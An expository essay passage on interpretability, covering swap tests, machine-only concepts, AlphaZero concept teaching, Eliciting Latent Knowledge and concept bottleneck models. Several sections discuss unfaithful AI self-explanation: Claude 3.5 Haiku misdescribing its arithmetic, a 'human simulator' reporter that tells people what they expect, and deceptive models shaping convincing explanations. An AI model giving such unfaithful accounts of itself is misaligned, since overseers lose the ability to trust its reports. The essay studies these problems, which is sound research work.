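*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a different method in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path through the network estimated the sum. A parallel path computed its last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate is about 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. When asked how it had reached its answer, the model described carrying the one. It could have learned that explanation from texts in which people explain addition, without using the method itself.

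The operator's natural model is correct about arithmetic and predicts the right answer, but it is wrong about where errors are likely. Someone who thinks the network carries digits would expect 41 + 52 to be safe because it needs no carrying. But with two parallel paths, the network could answer 103 if its rough estimate were closer to 103 than to 93.

An operator looking for a "carry the one" state might still find something that passes a swap test. Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed this with Llama 3.1 8B, which solves more than 99% of two-digit additions. In one example, 27 + 64 requires carrying and 18 + 11 does not. If a state for carrying exists, moving its value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find such a state with rotations, but a slightly more flexible linear map produced swaps that worked well.

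The researchers removed the two dimensions that the map had identified. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, a much smaller drop than expected if the network needed those dimensions to carry the one. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%. The direction that separated sums with carrying from sums without it was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions lined up for a real grammatical feature, whether a subject is singular or plural. Using the difference between sums with and without carrying, the same kind of map could also change answers by amounts other than ten, which are unrelated to carrying.

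The removal test isn't conclusive, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part. Other parts of Llama may also contain a real state for carrying. But the successful swaps alone would have been misleading about these two dimensions.

Both cases fit the argument in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) that what networks learn often does not match the natural variables of a subject. Freeborn thinks their competence often consists of many fragments that each work locally, rather than the few general principles a scientist would look for. An operator's natural model of a task is therefore a reasonable first hypothesis about how a network works, but the network's correct answers are weak evidence for that hypothesis.

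### Controls for a swap test

A high interchange-intervention accuracy is easier to interpret if researchers also run the same search on a network with random weights. In the task about matching pairs, a random network scored over 80% with a complex map, so a score of 85% for a trained network with the same map would be weak evidence of what it had learned. A linear map that scored 85% on the trained network and 50% on the random one would be much better evidence.

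Researchers should also test at least one rival algorithm that gives the same answers. Sutter and colleagues did this with a task that has three pairs of objects. The right answer is yes if the second pair matches and at least one of the other two does. One algorithm checks the second pair separately from the others. Its rival checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match. With linear maps, the first algorithm scored higher, and the rival's score fell towards 50% in later layers. With non-linear maps, both scored almost perfectly in nearly every case, so a researcher who had tested only one of them would have mistaken the map's flexibility for evidence that the network used that algorithm.

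The map's complexity needs a limit, and reporting results for several limits helps. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout the training of the 410-million-parameter model, while maps with one or two layers reached perfect agreement only later. The later success of the simpler maps is better evidence of learning than any score from the eight-layer map. For a direct mapping, the limit should be strict, because a map that is itself a deep network is an interpreter that the operator can't check.

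Fresh inputs should differ from the training inputs in ways that don't matter to the proposed algorithm. New names did this in the mango task. Geiger and colleagues describe a study that used linear maps to find the variables a model relied on. These variables helped predict how the model would handle variants of a task. For example, a question about whether a price falls between two numbers might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. For the tank controller, researchers could build the map at normal water pressure and test it at double the pressure.

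Testing a mapping on a second training run shows whether it holds for the task or only for one particular network. Sparse autoencoders can find different features when only the random seed changes, and the networks themselves also vary. Sutter and colleagues repeated the task about names on five training runs of the 410-million-parameter model. In one run, the model never learned the task. In another, the model learned it, but even a complex map failed to align the model with the algorithm, perhaps because the researchers had not tuned the map's training enough. A mapping that fails on a second network may still be correct for the first, but the operator will need a new one each time someone retrains the controller.

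## Machine concepts that people lack

A swap test starts from an algorithm that a researcher has already thought of, so it can only confirm concepts that people have. A machine may also rely on concepts that nobody has thought of. Suppose the tank controller has learned to react to a particular combination of pump vibration and falling inflow, because that combination comes before most valve failures. If operators have never noticed it, nothing in their mental models corresponds to the controller's unit for it, so the match is not one to one. Operators who look only for their own concepts won't find out why the controller sometimes shuts the valve early.

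### The argument for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for concepts that only machines have. They divide concepts into those that people and machines share, those only people have, and those only machines have. They assume, rather than prove, that the last kind exists. They also expect careful inspection to reveal differences in many concepts that seem shared.

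Their main example is the 37th move that AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, made in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move was very unlike how top professionals usually play, and AlphaGo won the game. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it had recognised a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of and still don't understand. A less dramatic example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI found in a network in 2017. Its activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment$_M$", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

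One objection is that existing words can describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this but reply that long descriptions are too cumbersome. People who had no word for "house" would struggle to talk about houses, let alone houseboats and courthouses. This is a good reason to coin words, but it shows only that the existing vocabulary is inconvenient, while the paper's title claims that it is inadequate. Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that naming a concept does not explain it. Operators who called the mixture of vibration and inflow "zub" could discuss it more easily, but they would still have to learn when it occurs.

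Another objection is that human and machine concepts will converge as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues expect them to diverge once machines outperform people, since people by definition don't know how to do what such machines do. That doesn't quite follow, because early chess engines beat people by calculating far more variations while using knowledge that people had given them.

### Teaching a model a new word

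Hewitt and colleagues also proposed neologism learning, a way to add words to a language model. A model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers give a new word its own embedding and use the word in requests such as "Give me a zub answer". They then train the embedding on pairs of responses, one that shows the intended concept and one that does not. Nothing else in the model changes, so the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

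In most of the first experiments, researchers used the new word to convey a human concept to the model. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Google's Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7. After 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of having hit a randomly chosen target, while random guessing reaches 69% after ten. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

One experiment instead trained a word to capture Gemma's own standard of "good". Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained the word on the ones it rated highest and lowest. When users then requested "extremely good" responses in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. When asked for an "extremely not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to give one. Refusals were often among its lowest-rated responses, so the word gave users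 a small clue about what Gemma rates as bad.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked a newer Gemma model what its new words meant. They trained seven words on 2,100 examples each. For each word, Gemma gave synonyms and answered a 12-item questionnaire, and another model condensed the answers into a description. To check these, they replaced the new word in a request with the synonym or description and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. In the table, 0% is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

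| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, although nobody had trained Gemma to describe them. But the test measures whether a description steers the model, not whether it gives the word's meaning. The description for "wrong answers" told the model to be unhelpful, or to reply with a random word or string of characters. That isn't what "wrong" means, but such replies would count as wrong, which may explain the score of 127%.

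Gemma gave some synonyms that made no sense to people, such as "lack" for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length for another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms". Both models come from Google, so this is weak evidence that models in general share these synonyms, but operators still can't assume that a familiar word will have its usual effect on a model.

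These seven concepts are all human ones that the researchers chose in advance. A better test of unfamiliar concepts used a new word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference response. People have no everyday concept for this property. Gemma met the requirement 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. The word let people request the property but did not help them understand it.

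### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could still read many human chess concepts from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players did not have.

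AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference. They looked for a direction $v$ in the network's activation space that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^-$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations along the preferred and rejected lines. In words, the concept is at least as present throughout the preferred line as in the rejected one. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality runs the other way. The researchers favoured directions that involve few neurons. They used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed about the best move, since the concepts behind such disagreements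 probably emerged late in training.

Many of the resulting directions were familiar or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

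The novelty test used 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. The researchers ran both sets through the network and kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games. This removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 initial candidates, 17 or 18 would survive both filters. Passing the test shows that a concept is more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, but not that people lack it, since a grandmaster could know an idea and seldom use it.

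Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the teaching experiment. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
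|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't moved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two afterwards.

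The scores are encouraging, but they come from only four players. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. If each of the ten changes had been equally likely to be a rise or a fall, at least eight would have been rises about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Because scores change by whole puzzles, this pattern of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least about 0.3. The average gain would still be statistically significant, but less strongly.

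The study also had no human control group. The researchers trained their AI student on random positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may therefore have learned to look for strange moves in general, although they doubt that players this experienced would be easy to influence. A preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final phase and then chose another. One player found the right move for a concept before the teaching but rejected AlphaZero's move afterwards, apparently without having learned it.

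If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they learned them from examples, without any new words. The researchers could describe one concept only roughly, as piece manoeuvres that span the board. This suggests that an operator can add a machine's concept to their mental model before anyone has named it. Any resulting match comes from teaching the person, much as students adopted the rules that Metagol had learned. But the grandmasters were among the world's best players, and their moves still differed from the machine's in about half of the puzzles.

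### A translator or a simulation of a person

People may not have time to learn every concept a machine uses. They could instead ask the machine to answer questions in human terms. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to train a machine to do this honestly.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. One such plan might let a thief put a screen in front of the camera and take the diamond. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the screen, but people who watch the video see only a diamond.

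The researchers would like to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" Training could produce two different kinds of reporter. A direct translator converts the predictor's states into human concepts. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. A human simulator instead works out what a person who saw the predicted video would believe.

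| What happens | Video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | "It's there" | "It's there" |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty stand | "It's gone" | "It's gone" |
| A thief takes it behind a screen | Diamond | "It's gone" | "It's there" |

People can answer reliably in the first two cases but not the third, so both reporters do equally well in training. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the simulator does better because it reproduces them. Accuracy in cases people can check is therefore weak evidence that a reporter translates the machine's own state.

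Someone could improve the training answers by deliberately tampering with the camera and recording what really happened, but this would help only up to a point. A reporter might learn to simulate a more careful person who checks for every trick people know. It would still miss a trick based on physics nobody understands. People could use AI to improve their understanding, but Christiano and colleagues point out that training might find useful knowledge faster than any process that also explains it to people.

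Christiano and colleagues also consider ways to make training favour a translator over a reporter that simulates a person. Preferring simple reporters could help, since a translator doesn't need a whole model of human reasoning, but translation becomes more complex as the predictor's own model grows, while the simulated person stays the same size. Limiting the reporter's computing time is more promising, because a translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out. They could not rule out this approach, but it would require training questions on which simulating a person takes much more computation than translating.

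Their method is to reject any proposal for which they can describe a plausible failure. These failures show that the proposals aren't guaranteed to work, but they don't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator. Whether it would is an empirical question that is hard to answer, because the two reporters differ most where people can't tell which is right.

### When one agent's concepts determine another's

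Nobody can train an honest translator if the machine's states don't contain the information that the human concept needs. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that under certain conditions they must contain it. They consider two idealised agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the agent infers but does not observe directly. Alice and Bob may use quite different latents. The result depends on two properties that a latent $\Lambda$ can have:

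- **Mediation.** Once $\Lambda$ is known, the observations carry no further information about each other: $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, so $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

Suppose the tank has a gauge at each end, and the gauges make small, unrelated errors. The exact water level mediates between them, because someone who already knows the level learns nothing about one gauge from the error in the other. Whether the tank is "nearly full" is redundant, because either gauge alone is enough to tell, except when the level is close to the threshold.

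Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any latent with mediation determines any latent with redundancy. Whatever fully accounts for the connection between the two gauges must contain the information they share. So if a controller has a state that fully explains why the gauges agree, that state determines whether the tank is nearly full, even if the state has a strange form. The reverse doesn't hold, since knowing that the tank is nearly full doesn't determine its exact level.

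A natural latent is a variable that can be recovered from any sizeable portion of a system and that mediates between distant portions, meaning they are independent once its value is known. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because any sizeable portion of the gas reveals it and distant portions are nearly independent given the temperature. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of whatever mediating latent Bob uses. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they are isomorphic.

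Natural latents are the only latents with mediation that have this guarantee. The first gauge's reading counts as a mediator, since knowing it leaves nothing more to learn about the first gauge. Bob could therefore use that reading as his latent, so the guarantee requires Alice's latent to be a function of it. The same argument applies to the second gauge, so Alice's latent must be redundant, meaning that either reading alone determines it.

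The first theorem also holds approximately. If mediation fails by $\epsilon_{med}$ bits and redundancy by $\epsilon_{red}$ bits, knowing the mediating latent leaves at most $\epsilon_{med} + 2\epsilon_{red}$ bits of uncertainty about the redundant latent. Wentworth and Lorell's example is two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. The second batch nearly always shows whether heads or tails came up more often in the first, with an error of about 0.058 bits. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often, compared with 1 bit for a completely unknown yes-or-no answer.

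These results support translation more than matching. They show that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but the function may be many-to-one and hard to compute, and each concept need not have a separate unit. Wentworth and Lorell note that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Natural latents also don't always exist.

The requirement that both agents make the same predictions matters most for machines that outperform people. AlphaZero and a grandmaster predict different results from the same sacrifice, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a translation between the concepts behind their predictions. In the vault, the people have only the video as evidence, and it doesn't show whether the diamond is behind the screen. The diamond's location isn't redundant across what they can see, so the theorem gives no guarantee there either.

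### Translating instead of matching

A direct mapping rules out an interpreter between the machine and its operators. If operators accept an interpreter, such as a tool that turns activations into text, the machine's units no longer have to resemble their concepts. Barez and colleagues survey several such tools. The logit lens applies a language model's last step to activations from the middle of the model, which shows what word the model would predict if it stopped there. Patchscopes copies activations into a second run of a model, with a prompt that leads the model to put them into words. LatentQA trains a model to answer questions about activations.

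But a translator trained on examples that people have labelled can become a human simulator, which writes what those people would expect. A translator for the tank controller may write "the tank is nearly full" because the clock reads 6:35, regardless of the controller's state. Researchers could catch this by changing the state and checking whether the text changes with it. That works for concepts they know how to change, but when people lack a concept, they have nothing to compare the text with.

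*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models teach their users through conversation. The model would keep track of what a user knows and misunderstands, offer explanations unprompted, and adjust them over many exchanges. In one hypothetical example, a talking version of AlphaZero finds that a player understands sacrifices but not complex positional play. It introduces a new concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone, and answers questions. In the real study, the grandmasters couldn't ask AlphaZero why it had rejected their moves.

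A model's fluent account of its own reasoning may not be faithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said it had added numbers by carrying the one, but its network had used a different method. The problem could be worse in a model that tracks its user's beliefs, because it could use that information to give an explanation the user will find convincing. Christiano and colleagues also worry that as models improve, it will become harder to tell whether a model's words explain its own beliefs or predict what a person would say.

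Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be the wrong tool for a deceptive model, and they recommend inspecting the network directly for safety-critical uses. They also suggest combining the two methods by questioning a model while changing its internal states. A deceptive model would then have to keep its answers consistent with what the changes revealed, which might expose some false accounts. Kim and colleagues propose this as an idea for future research and report no experiments on it.

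Evaluation is difficult too, because each conversation depends on the person as well as the model. Kim and colleagues favour measuring how well people do a real task, such as whether they find a model's faults faster. Such tests would catch explanations that leave people with wrong expectations, but not every unfaithful explanation, since a user could learn to predict the vault's video perfectly and still be wrong about the diamond.

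## Building systems on human concepts

Most of the evidence against a direct mapping comes from networks not trained to have one. Engineers who want a controller to have a unit for "nearly full" could list the operator's concepts in advance and train the network to use them. This is the best defence of the mapping claim, because people may be able to build a mapping they could never find in a network trained without those concepts.

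### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model computes its answer in two steps. The first part of the network, $g$, takes an input $x$ and predicts a score for each concept on a list that people wrote. The second part, $f$, computes the answer from those scores alone, so the output is $f(g(x))$. Training requires examples that people have labelled with both concepts and answers, but the finished network needs only the input.

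Suppose such a network has to tell crows from red-winged blackbirds in photographs, using three concepts, each scored from 0 to 1. For each species, it multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the species with the higher total.

| Concept | Score for this photograph | Weight for crow | Weight for red-winged blackbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black wings | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
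| Red shoulder | 0.1 | −3 | 3 |
| Thick bill | 0.4 | 2 | −1 |

The crow's total is 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 2.3 and the blackbird's is 1.8 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 1.7, so the network predicts "crow". An operator who spots a red shoulder in the shade can change its score from 0.1 to 1. The totals become −0.4 for the crow and 4.4 for the blackbird, and the prediction changes to "red-winged blackbird". The operator can see which concept caused the mistake but not why $g$ gave it such a low score, because $g$ is an ordinary neural network.

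Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older design for modern networks. They tested it on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, and on knee x-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis. In one version, they trained both parts together to minimise

$$L_{answer} + \lambda \sum_j L_{concept\ j}$$

where each $L$ measures a kind of error and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. This version misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for a standard network. Versions that learned the concepts separately misidentified about 24%. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did slightly better than the standard network.

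Building the concepts into the model also worked better than looking for them afterwards. Linear probes on the standard network mispredicted 9.3% of the bird concepts, while the bottleneck models mispredicted 3.1–3.4%.

Koh and colleagues also reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3, by replacing two of the ten x-ray concepts with their true values. They took the true values from the dataset, so this measures how the network responds to a good correction, not how often a radiologist would make one. One x-ray network, which they had trained with a low $\lambda$, got slightly worse when it received the true concepts, which suggests that its units contained information beyond the concepts they were named after.

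### Leakage

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage, in which a concept's score carries information about something other than the concept. Suppose every bird in the photographs has black wings, and the network scores "black wings" at 0.8 if there are reeds in the background and 1.0 if there are none. Both scores count as a yes, so the network is always right about the wings. But red-winged blackbirds often live in marshes, so the second part could compute 10 × score − 9, which is −1 with reeds and 1 without them, and answer "red-winged blackbird" if the result is negative and "crow" if it is positive. An operator who sees that the wings are certainly black and raises the score from 0.8 to 1.0 would then change a correct answer to a wrong one.

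*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a network that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

Training both parts together encourages leakage, because any extra information in the scores can improve the answers. However, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when the first part learned its concepts without being trained on the task. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false, and predictions based only on the true concept labels would be right 50% of the time. The network was right 69% of the time, because its scores reflected how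 much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, which revealed some information about the digit's identity.

A clinician could be misled in the same way. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical network that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the network's score for tumour grade also encodes information about spread, a clinician who corrects the grade will erase that information.

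### How researchers measure leakage

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two networks that both reached 100% accuracy on their concepts and on their task. When the researchers replaced every concept score with its true value, one network lost no accuracy, while the other fell 67 percentage points below the accuracy that the true concepts allowed.

They measure leakage by comparing how much a concept's score reveals about the answer with how much the true concept reveals. For concept $i$, the leakage is

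$$CTL_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $y$ is the answer, $c_i$ is the true concept and $\hat{c}_i$ is the network's score for it. $I$ is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and $H(y)$ is the number of bits needed to specify the answer. If half the birds in the marsh example are crows, the species is worth 1 bit. True wing colour reveals nothing about it, because all the wings are black. If the reeds appear behind every blackbird and no crow, the score reveals the full bit. The leakage is then (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

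A second measure tests for extra information about the other concepts. Across eight datasets, the first measure had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy networks lost when given true concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose another measure based on information and report that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

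### What reduces leakage

Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes of leakage:

- Training gives the concepts too little weight.
- The list lacks concepts that the task needs.
- The second part is too simple to compute the answer from the true concepts, so the first part does some of the work.
- The units can hold more than the concepts require, as when a yes-or-no concept gets a continuous score.

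The last cause is worst in concept embedding models, which represent each concept with vectors instead of a single number. On the bird photographs, these models stayed about as accurate when researchers removed up to 90% of the labelled concepts, so the vectors must have been carrying species information regardless of which concepts they were named after.

Rounding each score to yes or no before the second step would remove the clue about the reeds. Parisini and colleagues treat a network as free of leakage if it does this and learns its two parts separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are less optimistic, because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a lot about the input. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as leakage. The true values of those meaningless concepts would reveal just as much, so by Parisini and colleagues' measure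 nothing has leaked. But an operator could wrongly conclude that the network's answer depended on what the concepts' names meant.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that the usual training is at fault because it requires each unit to predict its concept but not to exclude everything else. The paper adds a penalty that pulls each unit towards a fixed number for each value of its concept, such as 3 for yes and −3 for no. In the marsh example, the penalty would push 0.8 and 1.0 together.

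To test the penalty, they left some properties off the concept list and measured how much the units revealed about those properties beyond what the listed concepts explained. The table compares ordinary concept bottleneck models with models under the strictest penalty.

| Images | Unlisted information, ordinary | Unlisted information, strict | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
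| MPI3D (objects on a robot arm) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (coloured shapes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two rows, the listed concepts are poor predictors of the answer, so the ordinary models could reach nearly perfect accuracy only by using unlisted information. When the penalty removed that information, their accuracy fell sharply. The penalty barely reduced such leakage on CIFAR-10, so it does not reliably prevent it in varied photographs.

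An incomplete list of concepts therefore leaves engineers to choose between a less accurate network and one with misleading labels. They can also add a side channel, which carries information from the input to the answer, bypassing the concepts. But as Koh and colleagues point out, the side channel may also carry information about the listed concepts, so correcting one of them may not fully correct its effect on the answer.

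### Language models built on concepts

No short list of concepts could cover everything a language model writes about. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that strict bottlenecks often reduce accuracy because they discard information the list doesn't capture. According to *From Found to Designed* (2026), researchers have only recently begun to build concepts into the core structure of large language models.

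Some systems use ordinary language as the bottleneck. *Chat-CBM* (2025) uses an existing language model for the second step, computing the answer from the concepts, so users can correct, add or remove concepts in words. This gives the operator more flexibility, but a large network replaces the short table of weights. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes image classifiers that work from a written caption. Adding one concept raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the 20 classes that a classifier most often got wrong. But the researchers chose a concept typical of the correct class, so the edit partly revealed the answer.

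The largest test of the design is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained with about 33,700 named concepts. Its concept units sit between the main body of the network and the final step that scores each possible word. The score for a word $y$ is an exact sum:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

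Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and the residual $\rho(y)$ is the part the concepts don't explain. Suppose the word "valve" scores 2.0, with 1.2 from "plumbing", 0.5 from "repair instructions" and 0.3 from the residual. Removing "plumbing" would lower the score to exactly 0.8.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That comparison can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. To separate them, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The concepts reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. This is good evidence that a language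 model can compute with named units while losing only a little performance, at least up to this size.

It is weaker evidence that the units contain what their names describe. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a unit called "sports" could also carry information about gender. The unit's contribution to each word would still be exact, but its name would be incomplete.

The concept names and training labels also came from language models. One model tagged millions of passages, and the researchers grouped the tags into concepts, which a model then named. A smaller network learned to label the rest of the training text. A language model rated the relevance of these labels on new passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 meant the concept was at least minimally present. Units trained on such imprecise labels may match the concepts only loosely.

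Madsen and colleagues also showed nine people only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. In 55% of responses, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% they found them incoherent or noisy. In a second test on 34 concepts, people rated the automatic names about as highly as names written by other people. These tests compare the names with the training text, so they can't detect leakage inside the network.

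### Model reconciliation

Another design leaves the machine's concepts alone and changes the operator's model instead. This is model reconciliation, the method behind Kambhampati's disaster robot. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, treat explanation in general as this kind of repair. If $\pi$ is the system's plan and $M^R_h$ is the operator's model of the system, the explanation is the smallest set of corrections $\varepsilon$ for which

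$$\pi \text{ is the best plan in } M^R_h + \varepsilon$$

Suppose an operator expects the controller to fill the tank through the main pipe in 10 minutes, but it uses a bypass that the operator thinks takes 15. The operator doesn't know that a blockage adds 10 minutes to the main pipe, a new pump takes 4 minutes off the bypass, and a booster takes 8 minutes off the main pipe.

| What the operator learns | Main pipe | Bypass | Does the bypass look best? |
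|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 min | 15 min | No |
| The blockage | 20 min | 15 min | Yes |
| The new pump | 10 min | 11 min | No |
| The booster | 2 min | 15 min | No |
| The blockage and the booster | 12 min | 15 min | No |
| All three | 12 min | 11 min | Yes |

The smallest explanation is the blockage. It is true and sufficient, but it would no longer be enough if the operator later heard about the booster, because they would then also need to know about the new pump.

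The search can add "the main pipe is blocked" to the operator's model only if the controller and the operator both have terms for the pipe and for blockages. A trained network may have no such terms. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that explanation requires a shared vocabulary, and that many systems trained on data develop representations that don't translate directly into human terms. They mention training the machine to translate its representations into an agreed vocabulary as one remedy, but this again raises the problem of checking that the translation is accurate.

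The system also has to estimate the operator's beliefs, which vary between operators. A system could use the same methods to lie, as Sreedharan and colleagues discuss, so an operator needs some independent way to check that the corrections are true.

### A separate explanatory model

A third design keeps a complex working model and gives the operator a simpler one to study. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, describe this as a general engineering pattern. The working model produces the results, while people use the simpler explanatory model to explore predictions and ask what would happen in other conditions. Existing software does part of this. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour near a single prediction, and other tools fit one to its overall behaviour.

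Engineers check the explanatory model by comparing its predictions with the working model's. Zhu and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which conditions the explanatory model covers and how much disagreement is acceptable. Engineers should also test boundary cases, tell users where the model is unreliable, and repeat the checks whenever the working model changes.

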